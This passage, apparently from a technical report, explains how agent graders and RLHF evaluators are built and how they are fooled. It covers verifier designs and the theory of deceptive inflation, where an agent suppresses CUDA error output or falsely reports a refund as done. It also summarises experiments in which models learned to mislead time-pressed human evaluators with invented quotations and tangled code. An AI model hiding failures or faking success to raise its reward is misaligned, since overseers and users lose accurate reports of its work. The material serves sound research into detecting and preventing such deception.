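The F1 scores on the two sets are not directly comparable because most criteria in the personal tasks are unmet. A grader that rejected everything would score 0.747 on the personal tasks and 0.504 on the banking tasks.

### Access is only part of the explanation

On the banking tasks, AutoRubric made far fewer errors than Agent-as-a-Judge, even though AutoRubric has no access to the finished files and Agent-as-a-Judge can open them. Accuracy therefore depends on more than access. A log that records the agent writing a number into a cell is often enough to check whether the number is right.

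Whether the grader can see the evidence for the criterion it is grading matters more. Sending a message may not change any files, so Archipelago's comparison of files can miss it, while AutoRubric finds the call in the log. This probably explains why Archipelago's error rate doubled on the personal tasks and AutoRubric's fell.

Access to the files helped with banking criteria that require recomputing a figure, where Gandalf was wrong 7.0 per cent of the time and AutoRubric 11.8 per cent. It helped little with fonts, colours and layout, where Gandalf's error rate was 16.1 per cent and AutoRubric's 17.0 per cent, although Gandalf could inspect the finished document. Tracing a value from one file to another was hard for every grader, with error rates from 14.1 to 28.8 per cent.

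A grader's F1 also depends on its underlying model. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4-Mini lowered Archipelago's F1 by 0.11, even though it could access the same evidence, but slightly raised Gandalf's. Across eight models, Gandalf's F1 ranged from 0.719 to 0.895.

Dücker and colleagues also tested Gandalf with and without the environment's specialised data tools and written guidance on banking conventions. F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881 in all four combinations, and neither aid had a clear effect on it. The guidance made Gandalf stricter, so it found more of the unmet criteria but also rejected more good work. The data tools may have added little because the agent had already saved the market data it retrieved and because many criteria state the expected figure.

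Gandalf could still open the files in all these tests, so the tests do not measure how much file access helps. Comparing the four graders cannot isolate that effect either, because the graders differ in several ways at once.

### Criteria first, evidence second

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which grades agents that browse the web. It gets no live access and works only from the log and its screenshots, in five main steps:

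1. A model writes a rubric from the task description, before it sees what the agent did.
2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each.
3. It scores the rubric from the agent's actions alone, then again with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims.
4. A separate pass looks for actions nobody asked for, such as adding a warranty to an order.
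5. It produces a process score and an outcome verdict.

The first step prevents the criteria from being fitted to whatever the agent did, which tended to happen when a single model call both wrote and scored the rubric. Rosset and colleagues found two other common faults in model-written rubrics. Some criteria required things that weren't in the task, and some overlapped, so the agent lost points several times for one mistake. They estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the verifier's improvement during development.

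A grading model may overlook the decisive screenshot if it receives all of them at once, and may never receive it if given only the last few. Choosing screenshots separately for each criterion addresses both problems.

The process score measures how well the agent worked under the circumstances, and the outcome verdict records whether the user got what they asked for. The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, counting only criteria that applied. For a refund, suppose the identity check is worth 2 points, the correct refund request 4, and an accurate report to the customer 2. Opening a support ticket is worth another 2, but only if the payment system is down. If the system is down and the agent does everything right, it scores 10/10, although the outcome is a failure. If it does everything else right but tells the customer that the money is on its way,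 it scores 8/10.

When Rosset and colleagues converted human process scores into labels, they counted 0.8 or more as a success. At that threshold, the agent in the second case would pass despite misleading the customer. A designer who considers this unacceptable should make honest reporting a condition for passing instead of a 2-point item.

"Process" means something different here than in CXBench, where an agent could produce the right records and still fail the process check by omitting a legal notice. In the Universal Verifier, the process and outcome scores typically disagree when an agent works well but an obstacle keeps it from succeeding. On WebTailBench, one of the web benchmarks that Rosset and colleagues re-scored, a GPT-5-based agent succeeded on process in 63.5 per cent of runs and on outcome in 39.9 per cent.

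They compared the outcome verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs, 140 labelled by Microsoft's staff and 106 labelled by annotators from an outside company, Browserbase. They also ran two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, first with the judges' original models and then with GPT-5.2. The table gives false-positive (FP) and false-negative (FN) rates.

| Judge | Model | FP, Microsoft | FN, Microsoft | FP, Browserbase | FN, Browserbase |
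|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The table only partly supports Rosset and colleagues' claim that the advantage comes from the verifier's design rather than its model. On the Microsoft runs, upgrading WebVoyager's model cut its false positive rate from 45 to 10 per cent, most of the way to the Universal Verifier's 1 per cent. But the upgraded WebVoyager also rejected many more real successes, and the Universal Verifier's design avoided much of that increase.

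The Browserbase figures are the better test, because the developers tuned the verifier on the Microsoft runs. In the Browserbase figures, the design cut false positives from 26 or 28 per cent to 8, but it also rejected 31 per cent of successes. That may be worthwhile for training, since an agent can learn to exploit false positives. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues found this in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), where a simulated robot's measured reward rose but the robot never completed its task.

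### Graders that collect their own evidence

No grader can recover a fact from a log that doesn't contain it, so some newer graders read the log first and then inspect the environment after the agent has stopped.

VAGEN, a grader built by Cui and colleagues, starts with the evidence that takes the least work to examine, which is the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these are inconclusive, it retrieves earlier screenshots, and if those are also inconclusive, it runs commands or operates the applications itself. On desktop runs by two agents, it agreed with human labels 92.9 and 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 and 88.4 per cent for the best competing grader.

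Letting a grader stop early saves effort, but it might treat a "success" page as conclusive and never open the ledger. A safer rule is to let it stop early only if it has seen the kind of evidence the criterion requires.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of two separate systems with that name. The system distinguishes attested evidence, such as a file or database record that the grader has read, from asserted evidence, such as the agent's statement that it saved the file. The grader can use assertions to decide where to look, but not to establish that a requirement is met. On a live machine, it marks a requirement "met" after one confirmation from stored data, "unmet" after two separate refutations, and "unknown" otherwise.

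In one case, an agent was asked to record a single video and recorded three. Two simpler graders passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store. But a stored file is not always independent evidence. If the agent writes "refund completed" in a report, the report proves only that the agent wrote it.

Unlike the Universal Verifier, this system inspects the environment or the recording before it writes the rubric. This helps it find out, for example, where an unfamiliar application stores its notes. Sun and colleagues require every mandatory criterion to follow from the instruction, so that the rubric isn't shaped by what the agent happened to do. The grader may use what it learns about the application only to clarify a criterion and to decide where to look for evidence.

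*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents the other system, which divides the work between two models. A judge writes the checks and decides when the evidence is sufficient, and a probe operates the computer to settle open checks. In one example, the judge had to verify that an agent had switched off a presentation setting. The probe took two steps when the check named the menu containing the setting, but took nine steps and failed when the check named only the setting.

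Wang and colleagues trained the judge with rewards of its own:

| Verdict | Without live checks | With live checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Undecided or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine when a live check is worthwhile. Suppose the judge's verdict has probability p of being right without a check and probability q with one. The expected reward is 1.7p − 0.7 without a check and q − 0.3 with one, so checking gives a higher expected reward if q > 1.7p − 0.4. If a check would make the verdict 95 per cent reliable, the judge should check whenever it is less than about 79 per cent sure.

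A trained judge with 4 billion parameters matched the official results 74.1 per cent of the time, averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks. GPT-5.4 with a few examples in its prompt reached 68.7 per cent and used about twice as many probe tokens. The trained judge's advantage came from the mobile and web tasks, which had only 100 runs each. On the desktop tasks the two were nearly equal, at 82.0 and 81.4 per cent.

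### What live evidence adds

Each of these three studies tested a grader with and without some form of access, which isolates the effect of that access better than comparing whole systems. The figures measure the graders' agreement with the benchmarks' official results.

| Study | Restricted grader | Full grader | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, desktop | Log and screenshots only | Up to two rounds of live checks | 74.1% → 82.0% |
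| Cui and colleagues, desktop | Log and screenshots only | Commands and live applications | 78.5% → 83.1% |
| Sun and colleagues, phone | Screen only | Screen, files and databases | 77.0% → 90.5% |

In the phone tests, the grader counted undecided runs as failures. Access to files and databases raised the share of runs it could decide from 45 to 82 per cent, while false positives stayed at 3 out of 41.

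When a grader has only a recording of the run, a stronger model can improve accuracy as much as a more elaborate procedure. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, Sun and colleagues' grader was right 87.2 per cent of the time using Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 87.0 per cent for a single call to the same model and 89.7 per cent for a single call to Claude Opus 4.8. The procedure helped more on the 284 hardest runs, where it raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's.

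Live checks also use more tokens and time. In the phone tests, Sun and colleagues' grader used 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for a model that wrote a checking script and ran it once. Searching a long recording can use even more, up to 378,000 tokens, roughly ten times as many as three simple judges together. But collecting evidence selectively can mean using fewer images. VAGEN used 11.9 per run on average, compared with the 14.1 that a simple judge received by default.

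### When the grader cannot tell

A grader that may abstain can avoid many false positives. Sun and colleagues compared theirs with a model that saw only the final screenshot and with the one-off checking script:

| Environment | FP, screenshot judge | FP, script | FP, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
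| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The true rate of false positives on OSWorld is probably lower, because about 18 of the 28 apparent false positives were successes that the official script had wrongly marked as failures.

If the designer treats undecided runs as failures, a grader that abstains can miss real successes. Under this rule, VeriCUA recognised only 60.0 per cent of real successes on ScienceBoard, compared with 72.5 per cent for the script. Abrich found a sharper trade-off when testing a checking system from Abrich's own company, OpenAdapt.AI, on hospital administration tasks. The system cut silent errors from 61.5 to 1.9 per cent of runs, but it passed 45 of 52 runs to a person, and 17 of those 45 were correct. On 12 tasks requiring clinical judgement, it abstained every time, so it had no silent errors and no confirmed successes.

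Wang and colleagues instead penalize their judge more for staying undecided than for being wrong, so it should always guess in the end. This gives every training run a reward, but the reward doesn't show whether the verdict was well supported or a guess.

### When checking changes the state

A grader that clicks through an application can change what it is supposed to judge. Opening a message may mark it as read, and pressing "retry" to see what happened to a refund may issue a second one. Wang and colleagues tell their probe not to modify anything, but there is no safeguard beyond that instruction, and each round of checks starts with the computer as the last round left it. They therefore record the official result before the probe starts and make only one grading attempt per finished run during training.

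Cui and colleagues use instructions and a second model that screens for forbidden actions, and they recommend a sandbox with limited permissions. Other systems restrict access more firmly. Gandalf works on a temporary copy of the files under a separate user account, and its tools can't change the original data. Sun and colleagues allow only a fixed list of reading commands on a live machine and compare the stored data before and after. In the phone tests, they also save a snapshot of the final state so that several graders can examine the same state. Restoring the snapshot takes about 15 seconds.

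### Writing a grader step by step

A designer can combine these methods as follows.

1. Write the criteria from the task and the company's policy before looking at any run. Remove anything that neither of them requires, and split or merge criteria so that one mistake counts once. If a criterion applies only in some circumstances, say which.

2. Choose the evidence for each criterion. A useful test is to imagine two runs, one that meets the criterion and one that does not. If both would leave the same evidence, the grader needs another source. For the refund task, the result might look like this:

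| Criterion | Evidence | Answer "cannot tell" if |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger holds exactly one new refund, for the right amount | Ledger entries before and after the run | The ledger is unavailable or its copy is out of date |
| The money went to the card the customer chose | Ledger entry and the customer's messages | The entry does not identify the card |
| The identity check came before the refund | Times in the tool log and the ledger | A time is missing |
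| The agent told the customer the true result | Text of the sent message, compared with the ledger | The result is still unknown |
| No other record changed | Snapshots of the database before and after | The snapshots leave out some records |

3. Save the final state as soon as the agent stops, and give the grader read-only access that the software enforces. Some evidence may arrive late. If the ledger takes a minute to update, the grader should read it again after that time before it reports a missing refund.

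4. Let the grader look at cheap evidence first, but accept "met" only from the source in the table. It can stop as soon as it has confirmed that one mandatory criterion is unmet, because further checks cannot turn the run into a success.

5. Allow three answers for each criterion: "met", "unmet" and "cannot tell". The run succeeds if every mandatory criterion is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise it is undecided, and the grader should record which piece of evidence was missing.

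6. Decide in advance what happens to undecided runs. The designer can send them to a person, leave them out of training or count them as failures. Leaving them out shifts training towards tasks that are easy to check, and counting them as failures penalises good work that the grader could not confirm. If many runs are undecided for the same reason, adding the missing source of evidence will probably help more than changing the model.

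## When human evaluators see only part of what happened

When a program cannot check a requirement, designers often ask people to judge the agent's work, but people can also lack the necessary evidence. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback.

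*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what an agent learns from evaluators who see only part of what happened. The agent may learn to make failures look like successes, or to sacrifice more than the evaluators would want in order to prove its successes.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two episodes went better than to score either one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. Evaluators choose the better episode in each pair, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the agent to score highly under the reward model.

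Let G(τ) be the return of trajectory τ, meaning its total intended reward. The usual model of an evaluator who sees everything is

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(β[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)]), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The number β is positive, and a larger β means more consistent choices. Researchers call such an evaluator Boltzmann-rational, which means their choices are noisy but they are more likely to pick the better episode. If a recorded refund is worth +1, a missing one is worth −1, and β is 1, an evaluator who can read the ledger prefers the recorded refund with probability σ(2), or about 88 per cent.

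An algorithm can run this formula backwards:

G(τ₁) − G(τ₂) = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

Here ln(0.88/0.12) recovers the difference of 2. With enough comparisons, the algorithm can find the difference in return between any two trajectories. It can then set one trajectory's return to zero and calculate all the others from it. The resulting returns may all differ from the true ones by the same constant, but this cannot change which policy is best. The comparisons may also not determine how the return divides between steps, but the best policy depends only on the total.

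### The return as it looks to the evaluator

Now suppose the evaluator receives only g(τ), such as a log or a confirmation page. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator forms a belief B(τ′ | g(τ)) about which trajectories could have produced this evidence, and judges the episode by its expected return:

G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | g(τ)) G(τ′), summed over all trajectories τ′.

This is the apparent return. Like any measured reward, it is the same for all trajectories that leave the same evidence.

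The evaluator's choices now follow σ(β[G_obs(τ₁) − G_obs(τ₂)]). The standard algorithm still treats them as the choices of someone who saw everything, so running the formula backwards gives

(1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)) = G_obs(τ₁) − G_obs(τ₂).

The algorithm therefore learns G_obs, up to a constant, and more comparisons only make this estimate more precise. Training then maximises J_obs(π), the average apparent return of policy π, instead of J(π), its average intended return. Lang and colleagues point out that direct preference optimisation, which trains the agent on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

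### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can rate an episode too high or too low. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation and underestimation errors as

E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ)) and E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ)).

An evaluator who sees only the refund page, and whose beliefs match the figures in the background section, values a "success" page at 0.77 and any other page at −0.43. If the page shows "success" but the ledger has no refund, the evaluator overestimates the episode by 1.77. If the refund exists, the same page leads to an underestimate of 0.23. Here are the averages for the two policies from the section on reward inputs, the ordinary refund tool (A) and the batch queue whose page always shows "success" (B):

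| | Intended return J | Apparent return J_obs | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Policy B | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

Two definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, which is usually the one that is truly best:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and its apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's.
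- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation and its intended return are both lower.

Policy B shows both relative to A. Neither term implies that the agent intends anything. Policy B counts as overjustifying because its page never makes a recorded refund look like a failure, even though the agent has not explained or justified anything.

The main theorem concerns a policy π_obs that is best for appearances but not in truth, and a policy π\* that is best in truth but not for appearances. If each trajectory always produces the same evidence, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π\*. The proof is short:

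1. For any trajectory, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's trajectories, its overestimation minus its underestimation equals J_obs − J.
2. Compared with π\*, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger for π_obs.
3. Its overestimation minus its underestimation must then be larger too, so its overestimation is higher, its underestimation is lower, or both.
4. Higher overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation. Lower underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

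Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a bound. If a policy's evaluation error is J_obs − J, the error of π_obs must exceed that of π\* by at least the intended return lost. In the refund task, the error rises by 0.71 between A and B, and the loss is 0.60. If a designer knew that the evaluation error differed by at most 0.1 between any two policies, choosing the policy with the best apparent return would lose at most 0.1 of intended return, and nothing if evaluators overrated every policy equally.

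If evaluators overestimate a policy, that does not prove that training chose the wrong one. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which evaluators overestimate the best policy, and others in which training selects a worse policy even though evaluators underestimate it. In another example, the agent gives up reward to hide a bad starting state that it did nothing to cause.

### When hiding an error pays

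In the first of two software examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log of what the commands print. The agent can add a suffix to the CUDA command to discard error messages, in which case the log still shows a successful installation but not a failed one.

The driver is worth 1 and CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation costs 5 if the log shows it and 5 + r if the agent hides it, where r is how much the evaluator minds the hiding. If the log does not mention CUDA, the evaluator believes with probability p_H that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it stopped after the driver. The table shows the returns when r = 1 and the installation succeeds half the time:

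| Policy | Intended return | Apparent return, p_H = 50% | Apparent return, p_H = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. A logged failure gives a return of 1 − 5 = −4. After a hidden failure, the evaluator weighs two explanations for the silent log, so its apparent return is

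p_H(−4 − r) + (1 − p_H) × 1 = 1 − p_H(5 + r).

Hiding the error pays if this is higher than −4, which means

p_H < 5/(5 + r).

When r = 1, the threshold is 83 per cent, so even an evaluator who thinks a failure probably occurred when the log is silent may train the agent to hide failures. When r = 5, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

More suspicion can also backfire by causing overjustification. If the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the best policy is to stop after the driver, with an intended return of 1.0. Trying to install CUDA and logging errors yields −2.5. But a suspicious evaluator, with p_H at 90 per cent, values the silent log left by stopping at −4.4. Training therefore favours attempting the installation, because a logged failure shows that the agent isn't hiding one.

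If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is the best policy, but it never looks best to the evaluators, however suspicious they are. Installing CUDA with errors hidden leaves the same silent log as stopping when it fails, and a visible success when it works, so it always looks better than stopping.

In this example, adding the commands to the log would solve both problems, because the evaluator could then tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop and would value both correctly.

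### When needless logging pays

In the second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the log mentions the NumPy installation only if it fails. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which confirms a successful installation but produces output that the evaluator would rather not read.

Relative to stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with detailed logging 5 − r, and a failure −1. If the log does not mention NumPy, the evaluator believes with probability p_D that the agent quietly installed it. Again, let r = 1 and let half of all installations succeed:

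| Policy | Intended return | Apparent return, p_D = 90% | Apparent return, p_D = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install quietly | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Skipping NumPy has an apparent return of 5p_D. With success probability p, detailed logging gives p(5 − r) − (1 − p), or p(6 − r) − 1. Needless logging therefore pays if

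p_D < (p(6 − r) − 1)/5,

which is 30 per cent here. Below this threshold, the agent gives up 0.5 of intended return to prove that it did the work. Above it, the agent skips the work and benefits from the evaluator's trust. The quiet installation never looks best, because skipping NumPy leaves the same log as a quiet success without risking a visible failure. Telling evaluators to be more or less trusting would only replace one wrong policy with the other.

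Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it switched where predicted in all but four of the settings they tried. These runs confirm the algebra, but they involved no language models or real people.

### How much depends on the assumptions

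**The evaluator does not know the policy.** In both examples, the evaluator's belief stays the same whatever the agent learns to do. Lang and colleagues also consider an ideal evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy and the workings of the environment, and updates by Bayes' rule. Such an evaluator makes no systematic error:

J_obs(π) = Σ P(o | π) E[G | o, π] = E[G | π] = J(π), summed over all possible evidence o.

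If this evaluator knows that the agent always attempts CUDA and hides errors, a silent log can only mean a hidden failure. In the table for the CUDA example, the apparent return of hiding then falls from 4.5 to its true value, 3.0. If the evaluator knows that the agent always stops after the driver, the same silent log is worth 1.0. Single episodes can still look better or worse than they are, but these misjudgments cancel on average.

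Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Nobody can state the exact policy of a large language model, and the policy changes throughout training. A reward model trained on judgments of an earlier version of the agent reflects what evaluators believed at that time about the meaning of a log with no output.

**Each trajectory always produces the same evidence.** If the evidence is partly random, the algorithm may not learn G_obs. Suppose an evaluator with β = 5 compares a recorded refund with a missing one and sees only the erratic confirmation pages. The average apparent returns differ by 0.54. But in half of the comparisons the two pages are identical and the evaluator has to guess, so the evaluator chooses the recorded refund only 72 per cent of the time. The algorithm would infer a difference of 0.19 from that figure. The subtraction in the proof is still valid for random evidence,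 but it no longer describes what RLHF maximises. A designer can fix this by giving the reward model exactly the pages that the evaluator saw, since those pages determine the choice probabilities.

**The evaluator is noisy but otherwise rational.** Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic, since real people also have biases. They also prove that no other way of choosing would always make training work. A version of their example for the refund task has three outcomes, from most to least preferred: money back on the card, a voucher, and an open case. The evaluator sees "resolved" for both the card and the voucher. Attempts to refund the card occasionally fail and leave the case open, but rarely enough that the card is still the best choice. No pattern of choices can make the agent prefer the card, because favouring "resolved" teaches it to issue vouchers, which never fail, and favouring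 open cases teaches it to do nothing.

Lang and colleagues make two further simplifications that matter for language agents. They assume the agent sees the full state, but the subtraction in the proof uses only each policy's average returns, so it also applies to agents that act on a partial history. They also leave out agents that shape the evidence directly by telling the evaluator what happened. The refund agents that falsely reported success do this, so they have more opportunities to mislead than the agents in the software examples.

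### Experiments with real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of these ideas on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters, small and old by current standards, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human evaluators then judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from the model before or after RLHF. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story at hand, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

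For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general chat preferences. For the programs, they gave a reward of 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
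| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| All judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. On programs, the evaluators spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

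In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions never received the story. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens of stories that average 5,000. According to GPT-4o, the shortened stories lacked the information needed for 86 to 89 per cent of the questions. In the re-run, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

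Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full story to both models. They also switched to a newer model with room for the whole text, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they no longer saw the measured reward rise while accuracy fell.

The missing text may not fully explain the reward hacking. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward hacking did not return. However, they define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, so they would not count a case where reward rises and accuracy stays flat. Wen and colleagues had reported a pattern close to this for human approval.

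In a reply included with the re-examination, Wen and colleagues say that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They add that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, so they shorten them too. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper does not mention these choices. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, where the code had also cut off about a third of the task descriptions.

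The human study still shows that a model can mislead people with little time more easily after training on a flawed reward. But the size of the effect on the questions is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because the model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it. In the terms used here, nearly all right and wrong answers were aliased, so the main thing the model could still learn was persuasion. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed systems that learned from users' ratings.

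Later work has found a similar pattern in the wording of answers. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent, an increase of 48 per cent. On a benchmark of political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8 per cent and empty rhetoric by 6.1 per cent. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) each rose by about 4 per cent. Vague wording can mislead, but these figures do not measure how often evaluators came to believe something false.

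*RLHS* (2025) concerns feedback that people give before they know the consequences. A customer who rates the agent at the end of a chat can't know whether the refund will arrive next week, even with a full view of the ledger. More evidence about the present may not help, so the designer has to ask the customer again later or estimate what they would say then.

Before collecting comparisons, a designer can repeat the check GPT-4o made on the shortened stories by asking whether the evaluator, the reward model and the agent each receive enough information to identify the right answer. If the evaluator does not, and nobody can supply the missing evidence, the designer has to model what the evaluator believed.

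## Correcting a learned reward for what evaluators could not see

Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators saw the whole episode, so it learns the apparent return instead of the intended one. A designer can correct for this if they know what evaluators believe when they see a given page or log. Lang and colleagues find that in some tasks this correction recovers everything about the intended return that matters for choosing a policy. In other tasks, several different returns still fit the comparisons, and maximizing some of them would lead to the wrong policy.

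### Fitting beliefs as well as choices

A belief-aware reward model averages its returns over all the trajectories that the evaluator considers possible before it predicts a choice. The weights form the belief matrix B, which has a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each trajectory, with each row adding up to 1. If G lists the returns that the model assigns to the trajectories, BG lists the apparent return for each piece of evidence. Training adjusts G until the differences in BG predict the evaluator's choices.

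With enough comparisons, this fixes BG up to a constant. Whether it also fixes G depends on two sets:

- The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evidence. Such a change has no effect on the evaluator's choices.
- The image of Γ, written im Γ, contains every return function that comes from giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards along the trajectory. Γ is the matrix that does the adding.

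Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits the comparisons if and only if it equals the true one plus a constant plus a member of ker B ∩ im Γ, which they call the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the comparisons determine the return function up to a constant, as they do for an evaluator who sees everything.

### Two small matrices

Suppose a refund can go to the right card, go to the wrong card or never happen, with intended returns of 1, −1 and −1. The evaluator sees only a page. These are the evaluator's beliefs:

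| Evidence | Right card | Wrong card | No refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Success" page | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Error page | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A "success" page has an expected return of 0.8 and an error page has −1. Lowering the return for the right card by 0.3 and raising the return for the wrong card by 2.7 leaves the expected return of a "success" page unchanged, because 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.1 × 2.7. The evaluator would make the same choices, so more comparisons of pages cannot rule out the altered returns. But these returns are 0.7 for the right card, 1.7 for the wrong card and −1 for an error, and an agent trained on them would pay the wrong card whenever it could.

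In a second version of the task, the agent sometimes also opens the statement for the right card, and the evaluator sees it:

| Evidence | Right card | Wrong card | No refund | Right card, statement opened | Wrong card, statement opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Success" page | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error page | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Statement with the refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Statement without it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

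The change from the first version is still in ker B, but it is no longer in im Γ. If rewards belong to states, opening the statement adds the same amount to the return whichever card received the money. The difference in return between the two cards must therefore be the same whether or not the statement is opened, but the change would alter that difference in only one of the two cases.

The learner can now find the intended return in two steps. It first learns from comparisons of statements that refunding the right card is worth 2 more than refunding the wrong one. It then learns from comparisons of pages that "success" is worth 1.8 more than an error. If refunding the right card is worth x more than no refund, then 0.9x + 0.1(x − 2) = 1.8, so x = 2.

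This relies on rewards being assigned to states. If they could depend arbitrarily on the whole history, we could not infer anything about the return without a statement from the return with one, and the ambiguity would come back.

### A proof of concept

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on their two software examples, in which an agent installs CUDA or NumPy and a simulated evaluator sees only a log. They gave the learner the evaluator's exact choice probabilities and, for the belief-aware version, the exact belief matrix. They chose four settings in which standard training picks the wrong policy. Intended returns are in brackets:

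| Setting | Standard training | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, succeeds 50% of the time, p_H = 50% | Hide errors (3.0) | Hide errors (3.0) | Log errors (3.5) |
| CUDA, succeeds 10% of the time, p_H = 90% | Log errors (−2.5) | Stop after the driver (1.0) | Stop after the driver (1.0) |
| NumPy, succeeds 50% of the time, p_D = 90% | Skip NumPy (0) | Install quietly (2.0) | Install quietly (2.0) |
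| NumPy, succeeds 50% of the time, p_D = 10% | Detailed logging (1.5) | Install quietly (2.0) | Install quietly (2.0) |

As before, p_H is the evaluator's belief that a silent log hides a failed CUDA installation, and p_D is the evaluator's belief that a silent log means NumPy installed successfully.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity because, although a silent log could mean a quiet success or no attempt, the learner can work out the return of no attempt from episodes that the evaluator sees clearly. It takes the return of a failed NumPy installation after installing Python, subtracts the return of a failed NumPy installation without Python, and adds the return of doing nothing. Relative to no attempt, the silent log has an apparent return of 4.5 when p_D is 90 per cent and 0.5 when it is 10 per cent. Dividing by p_D gives the correct return of 5 for a quiet success in both cases.

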